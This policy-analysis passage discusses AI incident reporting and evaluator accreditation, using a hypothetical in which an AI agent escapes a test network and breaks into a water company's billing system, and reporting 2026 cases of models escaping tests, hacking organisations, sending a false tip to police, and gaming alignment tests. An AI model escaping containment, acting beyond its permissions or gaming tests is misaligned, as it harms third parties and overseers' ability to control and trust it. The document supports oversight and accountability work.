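In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

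The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. It soon realised that pilots might not trust the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 it handed the work to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System roughly 100,000 reports a year. Analysts read them, call the reporter if they need to know more, remove names and warn airlines or the FAA about urgent hazards. NASA also publishes many of the anonymous reports in a searchable database.

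To encourage reporting, the FAA generally does not fine or suspend a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, even if the FAA finds out some other way. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Pilots have strong reasons to report mistakes, since the next one could kill them too and reporting may save their licence. An AI developer's employee usually faces less personal danger from a failure, and reporting one could drive away the employer's customers. Developers benefit from hearing about their competitors' failures, but they can do so without reporting their own. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, McGregor argues that careful companies have a reason to want fuller reporting because they may otherwise share the blame for careless companies' failures.

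The FAA can offer leniency to people who report safety problems because it can suspend their licences. AI engineers have no federal licence, so there is no equivalent penalty to waive. They are more likely to fear their employer, and the employer may fear lawsuits. A reporting scheme cannot prevent those lawsuits without a change in the law. The comparison with aviation works better for outside researchers, because the developers they fear can promise not to punish them.

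Anonymity is also harder to provide. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report without a name could come from almost anyone. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so competitors could probably guess the developer from a report that an unreleased model had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into a site with the answers. Removing enough detail to prevent this might leave nothing useful. Confidential reporting should be easier for the many businesses that use AI, such as the appliance chain with its refund agent.

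Pilots and controllers share a vocabulary for altitudes, runways and equipment. The AI Incident Database's criteria page contrasts aviation's clear definitions with the long debate over what AI is. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on the definition of "incident" as of July 2025. As a result, analysts cannot tell whether two reports describe the same problem. Paeth and colleagues found that even reports of self-driving car crashes often lack the technical details needed to tell one crash from another.

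This is probably the easiest of the three differences to reduce. Companies could agree to record a model's version, tools, permissions and last few actions without first agreeing on what an incident is. Those facts would have made the PocketOS deletion easier to compare with the other database deletions.

A scheme like NASA's aviation reporting system would not show how often AI causes harm. NASA warns that its reports cannot be used to measure how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. Aviation gets its accident rates by combining mandatory accident reports with records of hours flown. AI developers have detailed records of how much people use their models, but they keep most of them private.

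## Reporting incidents to government

Reporting an AI failure to government is a separate step from reporting it to a public database or a group of competitors, and it has its own forms and deadlines. American law seems to require it for only a small share of AI incidents.

Suppose a developer leaves an AI agent working overnight on hacking exercises. Someone has set up the test network wrongly, so the agent reaches the real internet. It guesses a password, gets into a water company's billing system and copies 3,000 customer records. The water supply is never at risk, and the company notices nothing. Nine days later, an engineer at the developer reads the logs and realises what happened.

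### Response, reporting and sharing

The developer can now do three different things, which FMF (the Frontier Model Forum) distinguishes by purpose, timing and direction.

| | Purpose | Timing | Direction | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response | Contain the damage and recover | As soon as someone identifies the incident | Between the developer's teams and the affected parties | The developer stops the agent and helps the water company secure its system |
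| Incident reporting | Let an authority know what is happening | After the incident, within a set period | Usually one way, from company to authority | The developer sends an account to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency |
| Information sharing | Learn and prevent | Continuous | Between developers, researchers, governments and others | The developer warns other companies about the network mistake |

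FMF warns against treating a reporting mandate as a substitute for the ability to respond, because a law requiring the developer to tell CISA would not by itself get the water company's password changed. It also warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. On the ninth day, the engineer may not know whether the agent got into anything else, and a confident early report could be wrong.

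### The ten practices of October 2026

In mid-October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents when organisations train and test AI agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on test environments. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had disclosed that their models escaped from tests and hacked real organisations.

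The first seven practices cover the developer's own operations. The developer should limit what agents can reach, prepare its staff, watch for unexpected activity, check that the monitoring works, keep evidence, shut down agents that misbehave, and confirm that containment holds before restarting them. Johnson adds that the agencies want outside auditors to assess these arrangements and senior executives to take part in decisions about restarting agents. The agencies also caution against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the testing group METR, had told Congress that month that developers were doing almost exactly this because there was too much data for people to read.

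The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. In the example, following them might look like this:

| Practice | Recipient | Useful contents | Sensible timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8. Coordinate with affected parties | The water company | When the agent got in, which account it used, what it copied, whether it left anything behind, and whom to call | As soon as the developer knows whose system it was |
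| 9. Notify government | CISA | The same facts, plus the model, how it got out and who else may be affected | A short notice within a day or two, with corrections later |
| 10. Share information publicly | Other developers and the public | The network mistake, the warning signs in the logs and the fix | Once the water company has secured its system |

The contents and timing in the table are illustrative. Since the practices are voluntary, none of them creates a legal deadline.

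Practice 8 is the most urgent in this case, because a criminal could guess the same password. The developer can also give the victim a full record of what the intruder did, which victims of ordinary break-ins almost never get. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise developers to set up channels through which outsiders can report incidents. These would help a company like Hugging Face, which detected its intruder, but would do little for the water company or two of Anthropic's victims, which did not know there was anything to report.

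For practice 9, CISA is the obvious agency to report to when an agent breaks into a computer system. It runs an online portal where citizens, businesses and other institutions can report incidents and submit malicious software, and it uses these submissions for analysis and warnings. In November it expanded the form to include details from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of the techniques attackers use (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The form should work reasonably well for the water company, because guessing a password is the same technique whether a person or an agent does it.

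Reporting to a cybersecurity agency works less well for other control incidents, a term NIST, NSA and CISA use for significant uninstructed actions that get past an operator's controls. Their examples include moving physical machinery and making financial transactions without permission. An agent that spent $40,000 of its developer's money on an unapproved order would not have used any hacking technique, so it is not clear that a cybersecurity agency should receive the report.

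Practice 10 has the clearest evidence, since OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to find its own. But publishing too early can expose the victim. If the developer named the water company before the company had changed its passwords, other people might try to break into its systems.

The agencies disagree somewhat about who should follow the practices. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to those that deploy such agents. It notes particular concern about unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The NSA's announcement (NSA, 2026), however, strongly encourages "all organizations utilizing SI" to adopt the practices, which would include the appliance chain with its refund agent. The announcement also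 describes control incidents as having "real-world impacts", while the practices include incidents that affect nobody outside the company. A developer that followed the announcement might therefore leave out an incident in which an agent broke into another team's server.

The document's areas for future work include severity scores and the use of AI to test the controls on critical systems. Severity scores affect reporting because some practices may apply only to more severe incidents. Until there is a common scale, a developer that wants to avoid reporting to the government can set a high threshold for reporting. For now, the agencies advise against using AI to test controls wherever an agent that exceeded its task could harm a critical system.

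### The May workshop and the revision of SP 800-61

NIST was working on incident response before the summer's break-ins. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to include AI in the standards, frameworks and technical capabilities of incident response teams. Those capabilities include "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that responders take to a site. NIST held a workshop on May 14, 2026, and published the findings that autumn as Internal Report (IR) 8621.

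More than 400 people took part, from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about the report, lists the main areas that need work:

- NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, including SP 800-61
- resources to help model developers prepare
- monitoring and the collection of evidence
- sharing information about incidents
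- who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users

The mix-up between Anthropic and Irregular over internet access, which neither company noticed for months, illustrates the last of these gaps. The water company would have a similar problem if the developer had hired a contractor to run the exercises on a third company's servers, because each company could assume that another was reading the logs.

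SP 800-61 is NIST's general guideline on incident response. It goes back to a 1991 publication on setting up response teams, and Nelson explains that earlier editions helped organisations build incident response as a new function. Revision 3, from April 2025, treats incident response as part of an organisation's whole cybersecurity strategy. It organises its advice around the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The guideline is voluntary for companies and written for response teams in every organisation, including those that have nothing to do with AI.

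At the workshop, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argued that organisations are deploying AI faster than they are updating their response plans. His abstract in the programme (NIST, 2026) refers to the four phases of the older edition: preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and the review afterwards. He thinks each needs rethinking when the target is a model or an agent. For example, a team can often recover from an ordinary break-in by wiping the affected machine and restoring a clean copy, but if a model tends to break out of its test environment, a fresh copy will have the same tendency.

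Not every attack that involves AI requires new advice. Nelson asks which incidents would justify changes to SP 800-61, and what advice it should give when only the attacker is using AI. The water company's staff should reset the password and check what the intruder copied, whether the intruder was a person or an AI. The advice in Revision 3 also does not depend on defenders having AI tools, which a small utility may well lack.

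Raunak and Cihon proposed a stream of work for each of their two categories: attacks on AI, and harm from its misuse or malfunction. The ten practices cover part of the second stream, but only for agents that act without instructions. In November, NIST still listed the update to SP 800-61 as future work, so revision 3 remains the current edition.

### Reports that the law requires

A few laws do require reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has done so since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. NHTSA, the car-safety regulator, has required crash reports for automated vehicles since 2021, under an order it last amended substantially in June 2025. The fourth scheme in the table, under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), is not yet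 binding.

| Scheme | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| RAISE Act | Much the same kinds of event | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
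| NHTSA's crash order | A crash within 30 seconds of automated driving, with a serious result such as a death or an airbag deploying | NHTSA | Five days; monthly for some lesser crashes | About $28,000 a day per violation, up to about $139 million |
| CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident at a critical infrastructure organisation, or a ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | A subpoena, then a lawsuit if the organisation ignores it |

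Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, and CISA missed the statutory deadline for the final rule, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), which also gives the CIRCIA deadlines. Mascellino reported that the rule was still waiting for White House review on November 10.

A report under SB 53 can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The state exempts reports from public records requests and will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state.

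None of these schemes clearly requires the developer in the example to report anything. The break-in probably falls outside California's definition for the same reasons as the one at Hugging Face, and New York's definition closely follows California's. The reporting rules for cars don't apply. CIRCIA would require a report from the water company, if it is large enough and the incident counts as substantial, but not from the developer whose agent broke in, even though only the developer would know what happened.

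When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as its length. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery, so the deadline never starts for a developer that doesn't look for incidents. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about Claude's false murder tip 81 days after the event, but only a week or two after finding it. If SB 53 had covered the tip, Anthropic would probably have met the deadline. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been much harder to meet, although it also starts only when the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred.

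Similar duties exist in other sectors. If the hospital's triage software counts as a medical device, its manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death or serious injury that the software may have caused or contributed to. The hospital has ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer. It normally reports serious injuries only to the manufacturer. These duties apply when a patient is harmed, whether or not the software uses AI.

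### Federal attempts to override state law

The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a single national policy. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of these laws, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal standard on reporting and disclosure that would override conflicting state rules.

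An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's reporting duty remains unless Congress, a court or a valid federal regulation displaces it. The same will apply to New York's. A developer that stopped reporting because of the order would take a considerable legal risk.

SB 53 offers a less drastic way to avoid duplicate reporting. California's emergency office may recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and developers can then choose to follow it instead. The federal standard does not have to require reports to California. Because guidance documents qualify, the state could in principle recognise a future version of the ten practices if it were strict enough. A developer that chose to follow that version would be legally required to comply with it, even though it would remain voluntary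 for everyone else.

### Candour, penalties and under-reporting

Supporters of voluntary reporting argue that people are more honest when they do not fear punishment. A company that has to report will have its lawyers write the report, and lawyers tend to admit as little as they can.

The robotaxi company Cruise is an example of this problem. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA, but its early reports left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. The reporting requirement did not prevent the omission, but it allowed the authorities to punish it. A company that leaves the worst fact out of a voluntary report may face no penalty, though lying to a federal agency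 can be a crime whether or not the report is required.

The argument against relying on voluntary reporting is that most people don't report. In January 2023 the FBI revealed that it had spent months inside the network of Hive, a ransomware gang. Its director said that only about 20% of Hive's victims had gone to law enforcement. This is unusually good evidence because the FBI could identify victims whether or not they reported. An AI developer may be even less willing to report, since it would be reporting its own agent's conduct rather than a crime against itself.

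Incident reporting has a longer history in medical devices. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress made hospitals report deaths and serious injuries in 1990. Yet when the FDA inspected 17 hospitals 25 years later, it found that some had not sent in required reports. Mandatory reporting probably helps, but someone has to check that organizations comply.

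A rough calculation shows why the chance of getting caught matters so much. Suppose that revealing an incident costs a developer *L* in lost customers and lawsuits. If it stays silent, there is a chance *q* that the truth comes out anyway, in which case it loses *L* and also pays a fine *F*. A developer that cares only about money will report if

*q*(*L* + *F*) > *L*, or *q* > *L*/(*L* + *F*)

| Cost of revealing the incident | Fine for silence | Chance of discovery needed |
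|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 million | 91% |
| $10 million | $3 million | 77% |
| $500,000 | $1 million | 33% |

The fines in the table are the maximums in California and New York, and the costs are invented. A fine of $1 million does little to deter a company from lying if it expects to lose $10 million by telling the truth, although real companies also worry about what a cover-up would do to their reputation, and their employees have consciences. Raising the fine helps, but the third row shows that reducing what a company loses by telling the truth can help more.

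CIRCIA tries to make reporting less risky for companies. Once the rule is in force, a company's report will be exempt from public records requests, and nobody will be able to use it as evidence in a lawsuit. Regulators generally will not be able to base enforcement against the company on information they got only from the report. The protection does not cover the underlying facts, so a customer whose records leaked could still sue using other evidence. This limit seems reasonable, because protecting the facts as well would let a company escape liability for almost anything by reporting it first.

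The other approach is to make discovery more likely. SB 53 protects certain employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, and the ten practices recommend outside auditors. Both measures matter more for AI agents than for cars, because a car crash leaves a wreck and usually witnesses, while the only evidence of an agent's break-in may be in the developer's logs. According to Johnson, many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened in the summer of 2026. If so, the public accounts cover a tiny share of them, and no reporting law would have revealed the ones the companies missed.

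### Several reports on one incident

Additional reporting requirements do not always produce more information. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, an article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a utility may have to report the same cyber incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. The staff who write these reports are often the people who should be fixing the problem. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should harmonise reporting by tying it to particular public purposes.

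The purpose of an incident report should help to settle its deadline. A warning to other possible victims is useful within hours, even if it contains only three or four facts. An engineer studying why agents escape needs a complete log and can wait for months. A prosecutor needs to know who made which decision. A single form with a 72-hour deadline would warn other victims late and serve the engineer and the prosecutor badly. CIRCIA deals with part of this problem by requiring updates when an organisation learns something substantially new. This requirement also answers much of FMF's concern about hurried analysis.

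There is a good case for requiring developers to report any break-in by an AI agent to an outside system, even one that causes no injury. Break-ins are serious enough to justify the paperwork, and it is easier to determine whether an agent broke into a system than whether it showed a "materially higher" catastrophic risk. Near-misses are better suited to voluntary reporting, because there may be many of them, they are hard to define, and a company threatened with fines might stop recording them.

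### What the victims get

Another criticism, made by Parnes (2026) in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, is that the ten practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". Much of this criticism seems fair. Seven of the ten practices deal with the developer's own preparation, monitoring and recovery, and only practice 8 is mainly about affected parties. Practice 8 is voluntary, so it does not give the water company a right to hear about the break-in, see the logs or recover its costs.

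The agencies could reply that the best way to help victims is to prevent incidents, which is the purpose of the technical controls. They also wrote the practices for developers. Victims can turn to SP 800-61 and CISA, but neither is much use to a company that does not know it is a victim.

Data-breach law offers a model for filling this gap. In California, a business that holds computer records belonging to someone else must tell the owner immediately if it discovers that an unauthorised person has obtained personal information from them. That rule was written for contractors and hosting companies, and it fits awkwardly when the business holding the records is also the intruder. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for agents, requiring the developer to tell the owner of any system its agent enters without permission and to hand over the relevant part of the log. The developer already has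 the log, so complying would be embarrassing but take little work. The water company could then change its password on the ninth day, rather than after a criminal had guessed it.

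## Certification, accreditation and independent evaluators

The ten practices recommended to developers include bringing in outside auditors, but an AI auditor needs no federal licence, and customers may struggle to tell good auditors from bad ones. Older industries deal with this by having another organization check the auditors. This is part of conformity assessment, the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether something meets a standard.

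### How a toy train gets its certificate

A wooden train for two-year-olds involves three organisations besides the toymaker.

- ASTM International writes the standard, which Congress made compulsory. Among other things, no piece that comes off the train may fit inside a cylinder 1.25 inches wide, because a small child could choke on it.
- A laboratory tests the train. It drops, twists and pulls samples, then tries any loose wheel in the cylinder.
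- An accreditor checks the laboratory. Its assessors watch staff at work, inspect the equipment and records, and look at whether the laboratory gets the same results as others on identical samples.

The toymaker then issues a certificate based on the laboratory's results. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates toys, accepts results only from laboratories with recognised accreditation. Accreditors also review each other under international agreements, so a shop in Chicago can rely on a test done in Shenzhen.

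The certificate is useful because any competent laboratory will get the same answer about whether a wheel fits in the cylinder, and that answer is obviously connected with choking.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI, works similarly. Private certification bodies, not ISO, audit companies and issue the certificates. Accreditors audit the certification bodies, partly against ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

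If the maker of the hospital's triage software applied for a certificate, auditors would first read its policies and risk assessments. They would then interview staff and check a sample of records to see whether the company does what its documents describe. The company would have to correct any serious failing before it got the certificate. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year.

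The certificate would show the hospital that the vendor has someone in charge of AI risks, assesses those risks and follows up on failures. A vendor without these practices will probably handle a fault badly. But the certificate would not show that the software is safe, because the standard lets the vendor set its own limits for errors and the auditors would not run the software on any patients. The hospital should also check the certificate's scope, which may cover only some of the vendor's products or offices.

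Anthropic illustrates the difference between certifying a company's management system and checking its individual tests. It obtained an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and in 2026 its models broke into real organisations' systems during four tests. The auditors' job did not include checking whether a particular test machine was offline, so the break-ins don't show that they were careless. Anthropic later found the break-ins by searching its own records, and keeping such records is one of the standard's purposes.

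### NVLAP and ANAB

Two of the several accreditors in the United States matter most for AI safety evaluation. NIST runs the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which accredits testing and calibration laboratories, including those that test encryption software, voting machines and asbestos samples. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a private non-profit that belongs to ANSI, accredits laboratories and certification bodies, including firms that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

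Neither appears to have a programme for laboratories that test whether an advanced model is dangerous. NVLAP can start a new programme when an agency or an industry asks for one, but its assessors would need a written method to check the laboratory against, and standards committees have not produced one. A laboratory could be accredited to run a particular software test under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for laboratories. That would show the laboratory runs the test properly, but a model could pass the test and still be dangerous.

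### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators of the most advanced models therefore work without this kind of accreditation. Until recently, they mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testing a model alone also cannot reveal the many risks that depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

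METR tried a broader approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. In September, after the summer's break-ins, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work under these terms. The six-person team has company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

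OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with four organisations and a narrower task for each.

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess the risks from Anthropic's models and how it manages them | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Find out whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
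| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | Judge how good OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are | Redactions, and no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

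Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Its staff can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends. In return, Transluce may publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full, unredacted report.

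Critics were disappointed by the assessors' limited access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be properly allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

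The rule on interviews could be the most restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo might have to find the gap in the logs before reporting it. Apollo can still tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

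Transluce and METR depend less on developers' money than one might expect. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR is funded mostly by donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, but it makes heavy use of free access to their models. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so METR can probably risk displeasing a developer.

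### What redaction does to a report

METR's first large study of this kind shows how much readers may have to take on trust. From August to October 2026, a small team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

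METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

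This is much better than silent redaction, because readers know what kind of evidence is missing. But they cannot check whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The public has to rely more on the evaluator's competence and independence when it can see less of the evidence. Accreditation is supposed to provide assurance of both, and the argument for accrediting AI evaluators depends on three premises.

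### Premise one: developers have a conflict of interest

A developer that finds a serious danger in its own model may have to delay a product worth billions of dollars, so it has a reason not to search thoroughly. It also has reasons to be honest, such as the risk of lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and a conflict of interest does not make its claims false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

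In two separate three-week exercises in 2026, outside testers from METR and, in one case, Redwood Research also found weaknesses that insiders had missed in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Insiders may have missed them more because they were used to the systems than because of any conflict of interest, but either explanation is a reason for outside checks.

The premise is sound, but it also applies to evaluators that a developer picks. A developer that chooses its evaluator, approves the evaluator's staff and decides what they can see can get a lenient report without asking for one.

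### Premise two: independence can be defined and checked

Some parts of evaluator independence are easy to define. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on "cool off" periods. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard on minimum conditions. An accreditor could check most of this from contracts and accounts.

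Personal ties are harder to check. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's staff would probably have to withdraw if they faced the independence rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Others object to evaluators' beliefs. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long been concerned about AI.

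Accountancy rules cover family and business relationships, so a similar rule for AI evaluators is possible. It would be hard to apply at first, because few people can evaluate these models and many of them know each other. A rule against unpopular beliefs would be unwise, since almost everyone who studies a danger for a living has an opinion about it. Requiring evaluators to publish their methods and reasoning would be better, because critics could then look for bias.

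The prospect of future business with an AI developer can also bias an evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but an evaluator that hoped for such an offer would have a strong reason to soften its criticism of the developer.

Gyges's other main objection is that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Accrediting METR would not change this, because that would take a law or a contract that binds the developer.

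### Premise three: the methods are mature enough to accredit

An accreditor normally checks whether a laboratory follows a sound method and gets the same results as other competent laboratories. This would work better for some AI evaluation tasks than for others.

| Job | What is known about the results | Ready for accreditation? |
|---|---|---|
| Running a fixed benchmark | Epoch AI came within three points of two developers' own scores | Mostly |
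| Running an uplift trial | Others can check the design, but the result depends heavily on the participants and the task | The design, but not a verdict of "safe" |
| Judging whether a model would try to escape human control | There is no settled method | No |

OpenAI points out in its advice on third-party evaluations that an agent's performance depends on its environment and surrounding software as well as the model. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same benchmark instructions and get different scores because one gave the agent better tools.

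The last row is the biggest obstacle, since most of the embedded evaluators are there to study loss of control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of it "nascent" and worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. A model may do well on an alignment test because training taught it to game such tests. Companies also don't usually make claims that are precise and standardised enough for an auditor to confirm or reject. Cotra was giving her own views, but she works at METR, itself an evaluator, so she has no obvious reason to play down what evaluators can do.

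This premise therefore holds for only some of the work. An accreditor could confirm today that an evaluator runs benchmarks competently, protects confidential information and discloses its conflicts of interest, but not that it can do the most important part, which is to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

### The proposed clearinghouse

In September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh set out a design for the whole system in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*. They want the federal government to create a clearinghouse between developers and auditors. It would

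1. oversee AI auditing firms, with direct government involvement;
2. accredit auditors against minimum benchmarks and standards;
3. collect fees from developers that opt in, and use the money to support auditors, including new firms;
4. assign an accredited auditor to each audit.

Under this system, OpenAI would pay the clearinghouse but would not choose between Apollo and Transluce. An auditor that wrote a harsh report would not have to worry about OpenAI hiring someone else the following year.

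Garcia and Siegel Singh compare AI unfavourably with cars, toys and company accounts, but their system would be stricter about who chooses the evaluator. American carmakers certify their own cars, and the government tests a sample afterwards. Toymakers choose their own laboratories, and public companies choose their own auditors.

There is good evidence for not letting companies choose their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to pick and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and knew that some of their measurements would be repeated. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is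 hard to know how much the assignment mattered. It also relied on repeat measurements, and nobody can yet repeat a judgment about a model's hidden intentions in the same way.

The design has some other weaknesses:

- Joining is optional, so the developers with the most to hide can stay out. Large buyers could reduce this problem by refusing models without a clearinghouse audit.
- Choosing the auditor does not settle what the auditor may see or publish. Most of the complaints about OpenAI's pilot are about access, so the clearinghouse would also need standard terms for access and redaction.
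- The field is small. With only a handful of qualified auditors, some of them already working for the developer in question, there may be hardly anyone left to assign.
- Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more open to partisan influence. A federal clearinghouse could have the same problem, and an administration that disliked an evaluator's politics could refuse to accredit it.

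The plan to support new firms is a sensible response to the shortage of auditors, though it would take years to work. The political problem looks harder to solve, but publishing the accreditation criteria and letting rejected auditors appeal would help, as these measures do for standards committees.

### Whether accreditation would freeze bad methods

Accreditation could also make today's tests harder to replace. Companies that have spent money preparing for a test, and laboratories that have paid for accreditation to run it, have a reason to resist a new one.

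Certification can fall behind the software it covers, as it has with encryption. Federal agencies generally have to use encryption that an NVLAP-accredited laboratory has tested against a NIST standard. NIST published one edition of the standard in 2001 and did not replace it until 2019. Each approval covers a particular version of the software, so a company that fixes a security hole may need a new approval. In the meantime, an agency may have to choose between an approved version with a known hole and a repaired version that has not been approved. AI developers update their models far more often than this system could handle, and a benchmark can become useless within a year.

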